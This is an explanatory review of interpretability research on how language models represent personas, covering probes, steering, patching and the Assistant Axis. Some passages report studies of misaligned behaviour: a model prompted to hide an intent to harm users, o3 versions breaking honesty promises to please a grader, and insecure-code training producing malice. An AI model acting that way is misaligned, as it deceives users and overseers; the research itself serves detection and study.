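# How language models represent historical figures, fictional characters, experts and other personas

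## What a persona is and how a model's internal state is read

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and it can write in the voice of almost any character that its training text describes. It will answer that the Earth orbits the Sun, but if told to speak as Aristotle, it will answer that the Sun orbits the Earth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) opens with this example, which raises the question of what changed inside the network between the two answers.

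A persona is the character whose manner, knowledge and views a model's text expresses. Examples include Aristotle, Yoda, an unnamed tax lawyer and the courteous assistant in a chat product. A prompt that switches personas changes only the activations, the temporary numbers the network computes as it processes the prompt and the reply. The weights, the billions of numbers that training fixes, stay the same. The switch might change only the model's wording, or it might also change the activations that encode which statements are true.

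### Why predicting text produces characters

A chat model begins as a base model, a network pretrained on a vast collection of books, web pages and code. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights until it predicts each next token well. A token is a word or a piece of a word. For example, "unhappy" might split into "un" and "happy". The base model computes P(w_{n+1} | w_1 … w_n), the probability of each possible next token given the tokens so far. To generate text, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

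What comes next in a text depends on who is writing it and whom it is about. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, illustrate this with a story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David secretly wants the same job and gives her a lukewarm reference. Writing that story plausibly requires some model of what each of them knows and wants, just as continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires a model of Obama. The network learns to model characters without being deliberately taught to, because doing so improves its predictions.

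A base model can already play an assistant if the prompt looks like the transcript of a conversation with one. In 2021 Askell and colleagues did this by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. Developers now add post-training, adjusting the model's weights to make replies in the assistant's turns more helpful and accurate and less harmful. The character who speaks in those turns is the Assistant, the default persona of a chat model. A user or developer can still call up other characters with a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation.

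### The role-play view and the persona selection model

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, proposed describing all such behaviour as role-play, partly so that people could apply words like "believes" and "wants" to the character without implying that the network has beliefs or desires. They built on a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, who described language models as simulators.

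In the simple version of the view, a chat system plays one character. Shanahan and colleagues preferred a version in which it maintains a distribution over many characters that fit the conversation so far, and each new line narrows the distribution. They illustrated this with the game of 20 questions. A person picks an object and sticks to it, but a chat system without hidden notes never picks one and only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. A user can check this by asking for the object at the end and then regenerating the reply, since the system will sometimes name a different object that fits all the same answers. On this account, the system is no more committed to one character than to one object. They described a chat system as "role-play all the way down," with no true self beneath the characters.

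Shanahan and colleagues took no position on whether the network contains anything that corresponds to a character, and they had mainly base models in mind. The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues published in February 2026, goes further on both points. They argue that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, so training on a reply y to a request x shifts the network towards the sort of character who would answer x with y. That would explain why training a model to slip security holes into code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, and why the effect disappears when the training prompts ask for insecure code.

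Some of the support comes from the model's internal representations. If post-training selects from personas the model already has, the representations it relies on should exist beforehand, and many do. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that classifiers reading emotion from activations work as well on base models as on their post-trained versions. A direction that separates the Assistant from other characters also appears in base models. Still, much of the evidence that Marks and colleagues assembled was already known, and a flexible theory can fit many known results after the fact.

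*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) tests whether a base model can detect a persona's hidden intentions from answers that look harmless. Amram gave the post-trained Olmo 3 7B, a small open model, a system prompt that described a secret desire to harm the user but told the model to act helpful and harmless. After removing every answer that looked suspicious, Amram used the matching base model to compute how probable each remaining answer was under two descriptions of the speaker: an assistant that secretly wants to do harm, and an ordinary one. The ratio of those probabilities, combined over 30 answers, distinguished the secretly hostile model from a model with no such prompt with an AUC of 0.94. AUC is the chance that a random example of one kind scores above a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. When asked directly which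 prompt had produced the answers, the post-trained model scored 0.36 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.48.

The base model and its post-trained descendant seem to link characters to styles in the same way, and in enough detail for a character to be detectable in advice about group assignments. The method failed to tell a secretly harmful source from a secretly friendly one when the outputs were number sequences (0.52). Because the hidden character came from a prompt, the experiment is better evidence of what the two models have in common than of how post-training produced the Assistant.

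### Is there anything behind the Assistant?

The most serious objection to the persona selection model is that the Assistant may be a mask. The wearer is popularly pictured as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, which plays the Assistant for its own reasons. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, has produced superhuman chess and Go programs from random starting weights, without human examples and so without human characters to imitate. Post-training also uses reinforcement learning, in growing amounts, and this could give a network goals that belong to no persona. In that case, knowing the Assistant's psychology would not be enough to predict what the system does.

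Marks and colleagues reply that training tends to adapt existing structures because this is easier than creating new ones, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb into wings and flippers. After pretraining, a network already has structures for simulating people who pursue goals, and post-training mostly rewards things a helpful and knowledgeable person might plausibly do. Marks and colleagues also note that post-trained models usually behave like base models outside the chat format. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a cat poem with no chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a programming notebook file.

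Not all of Marks and colleagues' evidence clearly supports their view. In one test, they wrote a message in the user's voice promising Claude Sonnet 4.5 a probability puzzle if a coin came up heads and a request to help poison a city's water supply if it came up tails, then had the model continue the message. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, while the base model, over many variants of the test, typically put the odds near even. Post-training had thus given the model a preference that affects what it writes even when the Assistant is not speaking. Marks and colleagues can read this as the Assistant's traits leaking into other voices, but a defender of the shoggoth view can read it as the network's own preference.

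They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which a simple mechanism chooses among personas. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a liar, or it might learn to switch, on that topic only, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case, the system would deceive its users even though no character was lying.

Newer results add to the worry but don't settle it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They gave copies of each version opposite beliefs about what the automated grader rewards. A late version broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time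 if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Reinforcement learning evidently strengthened a tendency to serve the grader. It is harder to say whether that tendency belongs to a persona, because human writing describes many people who work to please an examiner. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and expect that heavier post-training could weaken it.

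Philosophers and researchers also dispute whether the Assistant is a character like the others. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, an online essay, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who says Claude "realizes" the Assistant rather than merely playing it. Jack Lindsey, a co-author of the persona selection model, asks in reply what the model is doing when it continues a transcript in the voice of John F. Kennedy. The essay agrees with Chalmers, arguing that training in which the model acts and sees the results should favour the Assistant, because the Assistant's description of itself largely fits its circumstances, while a simulated Kennedy who can write in every common programming language has strong evidence that he is not Kennedy. This is plausible, but nobody has run the essay's hypothetical experiment, which is to train a model on coding tasks while telling it that it is Kennedy.

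Direct evidence shows that models bring their own tendencies to characters assigned by a prompt. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, had six models play characters from 40 stories and compared 3,846 decisions with what the same model chose without the persona. In about three-quarters of cases, the model's default choice was already acceptable for the character. Where the two diverged, the default was to hold back when the character would have pressed on. *Fictionalism about Personas*, a philosophical paper that treats personas as fictional characters generated by a model, recommends that researchers distinguish the model's properties from those of its characters.

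### Traits, types and individuals

Papers use the word "persona" for a single trait, a type of person or a named individual. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) uses it for tendencies such as agreeing with the user or showing empathy. In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), a "persona vector" represents one of the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion. A type of person, such as a lawyer or a hermit, combines many traits with a body of knowledge and a way of talking. A named individual, such as Charles Darwin, also has a biography, a period in which he lived and particular opinions.

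From here on, "persona" means a type or an individual, and "trait vector" means a vector for one trait. The distinction matters because a model can flatter the user without adopting a persona, and can play Darwin with or without flattery. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists roles and traits separately and scores role-play from 0 to 3. An answer scores 2 if the model still identifies itself as an AI but shows some attributes of the role, and 3 if it plays the role fully.

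### How researchers read and change activations

Almost all current language models are transformers. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) traces how one completes the phrase "Michael Jordan plays". The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of blocks, which most papers call layers. Llama 3 70B has 80 of them. Each block contains an attention layer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer. The attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier one, and takes the most from the tokens that match best. In the example, attention carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The MLP layer, which works on one position at a time, merges the two names into a representation of the athlete and retrieves the stored association that he plays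 basketball. A later attention layer moves this association to the last token, and "basketball" becomes the likely next word. Inside the network, a name at the start of a prompt can affect a word much later on only through attention.

Each layer adds its result to a running vector, the residual stream:

h_next = h + (attention output) + (MLP output)

In most studies of personas, an activation is the residual stream at one layer for one token, for example at the token "Jordan" after layer 30.

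Many properties correspond to a direction in the space of possible activations. If v is a direction of length 1, the dot product h · v measures how far the activation h extends along it. A "plays basketball" direction should give a high value at "Jordan" and a low one at "Einstein". The simplest way to find directions is to average activations. The role vector for "hermit" is the average activation over many answers that a model gives as a hermit. The trait vector for flattery is the average over flattering answers minus the average over blunt ones.

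Cosine similarity compares two directions:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Sturgeon and colleagues compared the direction that separates true from false statements in Llama 3.3 70B with the corresponding direction after further training had made the model broadly misaligned. The cosine was about 0.58, which is an angle of about 55 degrees. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near 0, so these two still overlap a good deal, but a tool fitted to the original model could give wrong results on the altered one.

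That tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted theirs to 800 true and 800 false statements, taking the activation at the last token of each. A probe of this kind learns a direction w and an offset b and computes

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Unlike a probe, principal component analysis doesn't need labelled examples. Given a set of vectors, it finds the direction along which they differ most, then the perpendicular direction along which they differ most, and so on. Applied to the role vectors of a hundred characters, it might show that a few directions account for most of the differences among them.

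A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into many small parts. It is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions d_i and approximates each activation as a sum in which nearly all the coefficients a_i are zero:

h ≈ b + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + …

Each dictionary entry is a feature. Marks and colleagues give the example of a sarcasm feature, which is strongly active on passages where people are being sarcastic.

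Two further methods change activations while the model runs. Steering adds a vector at some layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength, and a negative value reverses the direction. Adding the sarcasm feature makes the Assistant sarcastic. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. A researcher might ask a model about the Sun twice, once with the model playing Aristotle and once with no persona, then copy the activation at one layer and token from the Aristotle run into the run with no persona. If the model now answers that the Earth is at the centre, that activation carries enough of the persona to change the answer.

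These interventions are necessary because a successful probe shows only that information is present. A probe that recovers "Aristotle" from the last token of a prompt may have found a leftover trace of the name that no later layer uses. A probe may also track something other than its label. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that truth probes could be detecting how coherent a statement is, or how likely it is to appear in text. For example, "the Sun orbits the Earth" is false but appears often in writing about ancient astronomy. Li and colleagues (2023), whom they cite, provide better evidence by pushing activations along a truth direction and getting more truthful answers.

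Steering with a large α can push activations to values that no ordinary text produces, so a change in behaviour shows what the vector can do, but not necessarily how the model normally uses it. Comparison with a random vector of the same length helps to rule out that any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Patching avoids part of the problem because the inserted activation comes from a real run, although not from the context it is inserted into.

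## How a name in the prompt changes the answer

To answer the prompt "As Warren Buffett, give advice", a model has to retrieve some of what it learned about Buffett in training and write as if it were him. Researchers understand the retrieval better than the imitation because they studied it first.

### Knowing about a person

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, recall single facts. They gave each model an unfinished sentence, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and blocked the last token from attending to some of the earlier tokens over several layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. In earlier layers, blocking attention to the remaining words, which specify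 the fact needed, lowered it by 35% to 45%.

As in the "Michael Jordan" example, early MLP layers enrich the last token of the name with stored facts. In GPT-J, the enriched activation for "Joe Montana" pointed to words such as "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". Geva and colleagues add that attention first brings the rest of the question to the end of the prompt, and attention heads in the upper layers then use it to select the right fact from the name's position. A head is one of several units that work in parallel within an attention layer, each with its own queries and keys. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) adds that some heads attend mostly to the subject and others mostly to the relation, and that the network sums their contributions.

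The enrichment can depend on a very small part of the network. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched the base model Qwen2.5 7B for single MLP neurons that respond consistently to one person or place. For 99% of 200 well-known names, the best candidate was in layers 0 to 5 of 28. Reversing the sign of the Obama neuron's activation and tripling its size cut the model's recall score for facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. They also replaced names with "X" and activated the matching neuron at that position. For questions the model could answer with the name, the right answer was among its five most likely next tokens 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they activated another entity's neuron. Misspellings of "Barack Obama" mostly led to the same neuron. The causal evidence was weaker in the six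 other models they tested.

*On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) found that, by the middle layers, the last token of a famous name holds enough information for a model to write out the whole name. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) fitted linear probes to that token in Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and could also read off when and where things happened. But such results can overstate what a model has worked out. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) predicted when historical figures died from GloVe vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers based only on which words occur near each other. The predictions explained half the variation in year of death, but they barely put people from the same century in the right order (a correlation of 0.05). A probe can therefore do fairly well by telling ancient names from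 modern ones.

### Speaking as that person

A prompt can mention a person without making the model speak as them. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) distinguishes prompts that lead the model to answer as a persona, such as "You are a Hispanic woman", from prompts that lead it to answer about one, such as "Think of a Hispanic woman".

In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) prompted Llama 3.1 8B either to talk about a historical figure ("Tell me something about") or to speak as them ("You are"). They used 100 figures who died between 1890 and 1993, and trained probes on the model's internal state at the last token to tell whether the person was dead. The probes were nearly 100% accurate when the model was to talk about the person and about 85% accurate when it was to speak as them. When asked directly whether the person was dead or alive, the model was right every time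 without the role and 88.9% of the time with it.

Death is a special case because dead people can't answer questions, so Bai and colleagues also tested facts unrelated to the character. They trained probes to read the year from questions about the terms of US presidents. The typical error was 2.6 years without a role and 10.8 years with one, but the years stayed in nearly the right order. They conclude that a role shifts the model's timeline but mostly preserves its order. However, they trained a separate probe for each condition, and training would probably have removed any shift common to all characters. If they are right, the size of the shift must vary between characters.

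It is less clear that this shift explains the model's mistakes. When Llama played a character, its accuracy on yes/no questions about when artworks came out fell from 85% to 38.6%. But a probe could still read the release dates almost as well as before, with its error rising only from 7.3 to 7.7 years. An accuracy below 50% on yes/no questions also suggests a systematic bias, such as a tendency to answer "no", more than missing knowledge. In another test, the model, playing Marie Curie, wrote that it did not know who the 46th US president was, then added: "Let me ask my husband. Oh, he told me it's Joe Biden." Llama answered 93.8% of questions about presidents who took office after its character's death. Playing a person seems to change how the model uses its stored facts while leaving most of them available.

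### From one word to the answer

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, looked for the model components through which a persona affects the answers. They worked mainly with Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers. They tested 16 personas, each defined by one word in the system prompt, which told the model that it was a "good student", a "bad student", an "Asian student" and so on. The model answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects.

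The effect on the model's answers was tiny. It gave the correct answer a probability 0.27 percentage points lower, on average, when the identity had a negative adjective than when it had a positive one. On 272 questions only the good student was right, and on 245 only the bad student was. If the two were equally able, chance would produce a gap of at least 27 questions about one time in four. The statistical evidence for the difference in average probability is much stronger. Racial and colour identities showed no clear pattern.

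For the internal analysis, Poonia and Jain took pairs of identities and kept the questions that the model answered correctly only under the first identity. They copied activations from the run with the first identity into the run with the second, one layer at a time, and measured how much the correct option's score rose relative to the average of all four options. Across the ten pairs, copying MLP layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11 had the largest effects. Copying the first MLP layer's activation at the identity word alone worked nearly as well as copying it at every position. The effect of copying only that position faded quickly in later layers.

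Some of this follows from the design, because the two prompts usually differed in a single token and any difference between the runs had to begin there. The interaction between the two groups of layers is more informative. Some attention heads attended unusually strongly to racial identity words, but they did so much less when Poonia and Jain copied early MLP activations from a "good student" run into an "Asian student" run. The early MLP layers therefore seem to build a representation of the identity that the middle attention layers use, much as early layers add information to the representation of a name in Geva and colleagues' account of factual recall.

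Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave similar results, though Qwen's 18th MLP layer and first attention layer also had large effects. All three models are small. The test also includes only questions on which the identity changed the answer, and the model was probably nearly undecided on many of those. It is a good way to find a path by which an identity affects the answer, but answering as Buffett requires changing far more than the choice between A and B.

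### Adding a persona to a task

*As X, Do Y* (Xu, 2026) studied fuller role prompts, in which X is the persona and Y is the task. The first set of prompts paired each of four personas (Warren Buffett, Karl Marx, Yoda and Maya Angelou) with each of three tasks: commenting on universal basic income, writing a haiku about Monday mornings and recommending a book. Xu wanted to know whether the combined effect of persona and task on the activation is roughly the sum of their separate effects.

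Each combination requires four prompts. The neutral persona is "a thoughtful person" and the neutral task is to advise someone facing a difficult decision. The table shows shortened prompts for Buffett and the haiku, with invented two-dimensional activations.

| Prompt | Symbol | Invented activation |
|---|---|---|
| As a thoughtful person, give advice | h_BB | (1, 1) |
| As Warren Buffett, give advice | h_XB | (4, 2) |
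| As a thoughtful person, write a haiku | h_BY | (0, 5) |
| As Warren Buffett, write a haiku | h_XY | (3.5, 5.5) |

The persona effect, the task effect and the combined effect are differences from the neutral prompt:

ΔX = h_XB − h_BB = (3, 1)

ΔY = h_BY − h_BB = (−1, 4)

ΔXY = h_XY − h_BB = (2.5, 4.5)

The interaction term is whatever the sum fails to explain:

Inter = ΔXY − ΔX − ΔY = (0.5, −0.5)

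Adding the two separate effects to the neutral activation predicts (3, 6) for Buffett's haiku, close to the actual (3.5, 5.5). If Buffett's name affected haikus differently from advice, the interaction term would be larger.

In the real experiment, Xu ran the combined prompt, replaced the activation at one layer and token with the predicted one, and checked how far this changed the model's predictions for the next ten tokens. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions P and Q:

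D(P‖Q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

D is 0 when the distributions P and Q match. If P gives two words equal probability, D is about 0.02 when Q gives them 60% and 40%, and about 0.5 when Q gives them 90% and 10%. Xu treats values below 0.1 as essentially no change.

Xu repeated the test with 48 combinations of six tasks and eight longer personas, including a software engineer, a doctor and a chef. The table gives the median divergence, where Xu reported it, in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers.

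| Prompts | Replaced activation | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 short | Last prompt token | 0.0004 | 0.033 | 0.371 | 1.371 |
| 12 short | First reply token | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.049 | – |
| 48 long | Last prompt token | – | 0.072 | 0.229 | 0.518 |
| 48 long | First reply token | – | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.157 |

Adding the separate effects of persona and task predicts their combined effect well in the early and middle layers. The prediction gets worse with depth, more slowly at the first reply token than at the end of the prompt. Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters showed the same general pattern on the short prompts, and the smaller one showed it on the long prompts too. The sum also points in a similar direction to the combined effect. At layer 14 of Gemma, with the long personas, the two had a cosine of 0.818 at the last prompt token,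 while the persona and task effects had a cosine of only 0.171 with each other. The interaction term was not small, but it changed the overall direction only a little.

The low divergence in early layers is limited evidence that the replacement was accurate, because the persona text was still in the prompt. Later layers could attend to that text and correct errors in the replacement, so even an inaccurate activation at layer 6 might cause little divergence. A useful comparison would be the divergence after a replacement that leaves out the persona.

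Xu ran a version of that comparison on the text the model wrote. For each long persona, Xu listed words that its description suggests, such as "scalability" for the engineer and "symptoms" for the doctor. Gemma then wrote 80 tokens for each of 24 combinations of persona and task under four conditions. At least one of the listed words appeared in:

- 16 of 24 replies to the normal prompt
- 14 of 24 when Xu substituted the predicted activation at layer 14 of the last prompt token
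- 15 of 24 when Xu subtracted the persona effect ΔX there
- 1 of 24 when the prompt contained no persona

Xu takes the second result to confirm that the sum preserves the persona. But subtracting the persona's contribution did no more damage than replacing the activation with the sum, so this test cannot show that the activation carried the persona. The test does show that the persona text matters a lot. The word lists are also rough, since the teacher's list includes "for example" and "imagine".

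### Why a stored vector cannot replace the persona text

Xu tested whether one activation in Gemma holds the persona, in which case a developer could compute it once and insert it instead of including the description in the prompt. Xu began the new prompt with "As a thoughtful person" and compared the model's predictions with those it made under the full persona description. The median divergence was 3.05 with no intervention. Inserting the predicted activation at layer 14 of the last prompt token reduced it only to 2.84, and inserting the true activation, copied from the run with the full description, only to 2.64. Inserting predicted activations at three or five layers gave about 2.8, and at seven or nine layers the divergence was almost as high as with no intervention.

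Even the true activation failed, so errors in the addition are not the main problem. Xu's explanation is that the persona is spread over the prompt. As the model writes each word of a reply as a doctor, it can attend to "symptoms", "differential diagnoses" and the rest of the description, using the activations at those positions in every layer. After the swap, those positions are gone, and later tokens can attend only to "a thoughtful person" and one altered activation. This also explains why subtracting ΔX at one position hardly changed the replies. A direct test, which Xu did not run, would leave the description in place and block attention to it, as Geva and colleagues did with names.

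Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, studied a related case, prompts that give a model a trait such as flattery. They ran the same reply through the model with and without the instruction and subtracted the activations. The instruction changed some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, so adding the same vector everywhere imitates it poorly. They also trained vectors to imitate the instruction. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering with these vectors at every layer matched or slightly beat the prompt at a similar level of coherence, while a standard vector added at one layer did far worse. A set of vectors can therefore replace a prompt for some traits, if it is applied in enough places.

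Steering vectors may work less well for named people than for personality traits. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100 and a prompt scored 87.9. For public figures such as Marie Curie and Albert Einstein, steering scored 51.4 and a prompt scored 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can shift the model's manner but cannot supply biographical knowledge that the context has not already activated. A vector added at layer 15 may also come too late to start the model's access to facts about a person, which in Yona and colleagues' experiments began in the first few layers, at the name itself.

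### Why studies point to different layers

Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, locate personas in much later layers than Poonia and Jain do. They studied Llama 3 8B and models of similar size from the Granite and Mistral families, all with 32 layers. They tested 14 personas, each defined by a personality trait, ethical theory or political view. For each persona, they gave the models statements that fit it and statements that did not, such as "I believe strongly in family values and traditions" for a conservative. They then measured how well the last token's activations at each layer separated the two sets of statements. The separation was greatest in layers 20 to 31.

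Some of that gap may reflect scale, because activations usually grow as each layer adds to the residual stream. For agreeableness in Llama 3, the distance between the centres of the two groups rose from 0.4 at layer 1 to 27.6 at layer 31. The silhouette score, which compares distances within and between groups and so does not depend on scale, rose only from 0.50 to 0.79. Separation improves with depth, but the statements were already partly separable near the start.

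Cintas and colleagues also searched Llama 3's last layer for the numbers that best marked each persona. The five ethical theories shared 719 of the 4,096 numbers, and each had only 15 to 57 to itself. The four political views shared 386 and had 84 to 227 each. Political views are therefore more distinct in that layer than ethical theories. The experiment measured how the models represent statements that express a view. The researchers did not tell the models to be conservative or utilitarian, and a model could represent a character it is playing differently.

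The studies also asked different questions of different models, so their layer numbers are not rival estimates of one quantity.

| Study | What it measured | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Yona and colleagues | Neurons that respond to one name | 0–5 of 28 |
| Poonia and Jain | Layers where copying activations restores an answer | MLP 1–3 and attention 9–11 of 16 |
| Xu | Layers where persona and task effects add up | Up to about 10 of 26 |
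| Cintas and colleagues | Layers where statements separate best | 20–31 of 32 |

A persona can first have an effect at one layer, be easiest to detect at another and be easiest to steer at a third. The effect of "Warren Buffett" starts at the name, in the early layers. Attention later carries it to the end of the prompt and into the reply, where each layer can build on it. The activation in the last layers has to determine the next word, so personas that favour different words should be easy to tell apart there. Results also depend on which token a study examines. Poonia and Jain found the early effect at the identity word, while Cintas and colleagues looked at the end of a sentence. *Many Are My Names* (2026) describes features at layer 9 of a Gemma model that already concern who will speak, and *The Assistant Axis* takes its role vectors from middle layers.

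The layer at which a persona can be detected depends on the detection method. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested this in Gemma 2 2B, though with simpler concepts than personas. A small neural network could detect one concept, sequences, at layer 5, while a linear method could not until layer 20.

Steering also differs from reading because its effect depends on how later layers process the change. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tried to make Qwen2.5-Omni 7B write more joyfully. Their probes read emotion best at layer 27, the last of the 28, but adding a joy vector there raised a classifier's joy score by only 0.02, no more than a random vector did. Adding it at four earlier layers, from 10 to 22, raised the score by 0.55. The paper's headline 26-fold difference therefore compares four layers with one. A fairer comparison is with layer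 18 alone, where the vector raised the score by 0.15. With only 30 prompts, even that increase could be chance. In another of their three models, the best layer for steering came after the best layer for reading, so no simple rule links the two.

Even within a single layer, the direction that reads a concept best can differ from the one that steers it best. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that they differed in all three models it tested. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering at a single layer faded within a few layers, while the effect of steering over a range of layers lasted to the output. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had found a similar problem with editing facts, where knowing where a fact appears to be stored explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation in how well an edit worked.

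The parts of a model that produce a character trait can also be the best place to steer it. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found that the directions for traits such as humour and flattery turn sharply at one attention layer and then stay stable. This happened at layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B and layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Three heads in that layer contributed most, and steering them brought out the traits with less damage to the text than steering the whole residual stream. When they switched off the heads that contributed most in Qwen, starting with those in layer 20, prompts that normally produced a trait largely stopped working, while the model's MMLU score held steady. In two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B, they found such heads in several layers, so the single turning point may occur only in small models.

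## How hundreds of characters are arranged in one space

Poonia and Jain compared 16 identities and Xu compared 12 personas, too few to show how characters in general relate to one another. In *The Assistant Axis*, published in January 2026, Christina Lu and colleagues measured hundreds of characters in the same way to see which ones a model represents similarly and where the default Assistant falls among them. They studied the chat models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

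### From replies to points

The procedure has six steps:

1. Lu and colleagues drew up a list of 275 roles with Claude Sonnet 4, ranging from "editor" and "gamer" to "oracle" and "hive". Claude also wrote five system prompts for each role.
2. Under each system prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies per role. Different characters should answer the questions differently. One of them is "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?"
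3. GPT-4.1 mini scored each reply from 0 to 3 for role-play. Lu and colleagues kept the full role-play (3) and, separately, the replies in which the model still called itself an AI (2). They dropped any group with fewer than ten replies.
4. They averaged the middle-layer activations over all the reply tokens in each group. The result is a role vector.
5. They subtracted the mean of all the role vectors from each one, which leaves only what distinguishes the roles.
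6. They ran principal component analysis on the centred vectors.

*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), which reuses the recipe to build detectors of deception and flattery, writes step 4 as a formula. In simplified notation, the role vector for persona p is

v_p = (1/n) Σ_q mean_t h_t(p, q)

Here h_t(p, q) is the activation at token t of the reply to question q, and n is the number of replies.

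Because of step 3, one role can produce two vectors, such as one for a robot that admits to being a language model and one for a robot that doesn't. Each of the three models had between 377 and 463 role vectors. Lu and colleagues also collected 1,200 replies from each model as its ordinary self, using the same questions with either no system prompt or a plain one such as "Respond as yourself".

### The main differences between characters

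A few directions account for most of the differences among the roles. Each model's activations have thousands of dimensions, but 4 components explain 70% of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Lu and colleagues call the space spanned by these components "persona space".

The 70% threshold is arbitrary. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) avoids it by using the participation ratio:

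PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

Here λ_i is the variance along component i. If ten components share the variance equally, PR is 10, and if one component has nearly all of it, PR is close to 1. In a Qwen3 model, fine-tuning on insecure code changed PR only slightly and unevenly in most layers, but lowered it more clearly in the last ones. The variety among prompted personas therefore largely remained.

The table shows some of the roles that Lu and colleagues list at the two ends of the first three components.

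| Component | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | bohemian, trickster, bard ↔ engineer, analyst, researcher | bohemian, wanderer, trickster ↔ evaluator, reviewer, consultant | ghost, leviathan, bard ↔ evaluator, reviewer, consultant |
| Second | chef, bartender, podcaster ↔ synthesizer, theorist, summarizer | swarm, hive, purist ↔ amateur, teenager, influencer | swarm, hive, avatar ↔ amateur, teenager, comedian |
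| Third | archaeologist, composer, philosopher ↔ teacher, tutor, instructor | caregiver, counselor, healer ↔ hacker, spy, smuggler | idealist, survivor, blogger ↔ robot, mathematician, virus |

The first component is much the same in all three models. Lu and colleagues compared how strongly each role lines up with it, and the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. For the second component, the correlation between Qwen and Llama is still high (0.89), and in both models it seems to separate collective beings from individuals. Gemma's second component has a correlation below 0.61 with each of theirs and looks more like a contrast between informal and systematic characters. For the third, the correlation between Qwen and Llama is only 0.56, and Gemma's component is nearly unrelated to both. Lu and colleagues named the components by reading lists like these, and they put question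 marks after their names for the third.

The default Assistant is close to one end of the first component, 3% of the full range from the edge. It is fairly average on each of the next nine components, where it is at least 27% of the range from either end.

### Professional roles and influencers

Roles that involve analysing, reviewing or advising lie closest to the Assistant. Besides those in the table, the 50 closest roles include the lawyer, the economist, the accountant and the nutritionist. But an occupation alone doesn't place a role near the Assistant. "Actor" is among the five roles at the far end of Qwen's first component, and the chef and the bartender stand out in Gemma for their informality.

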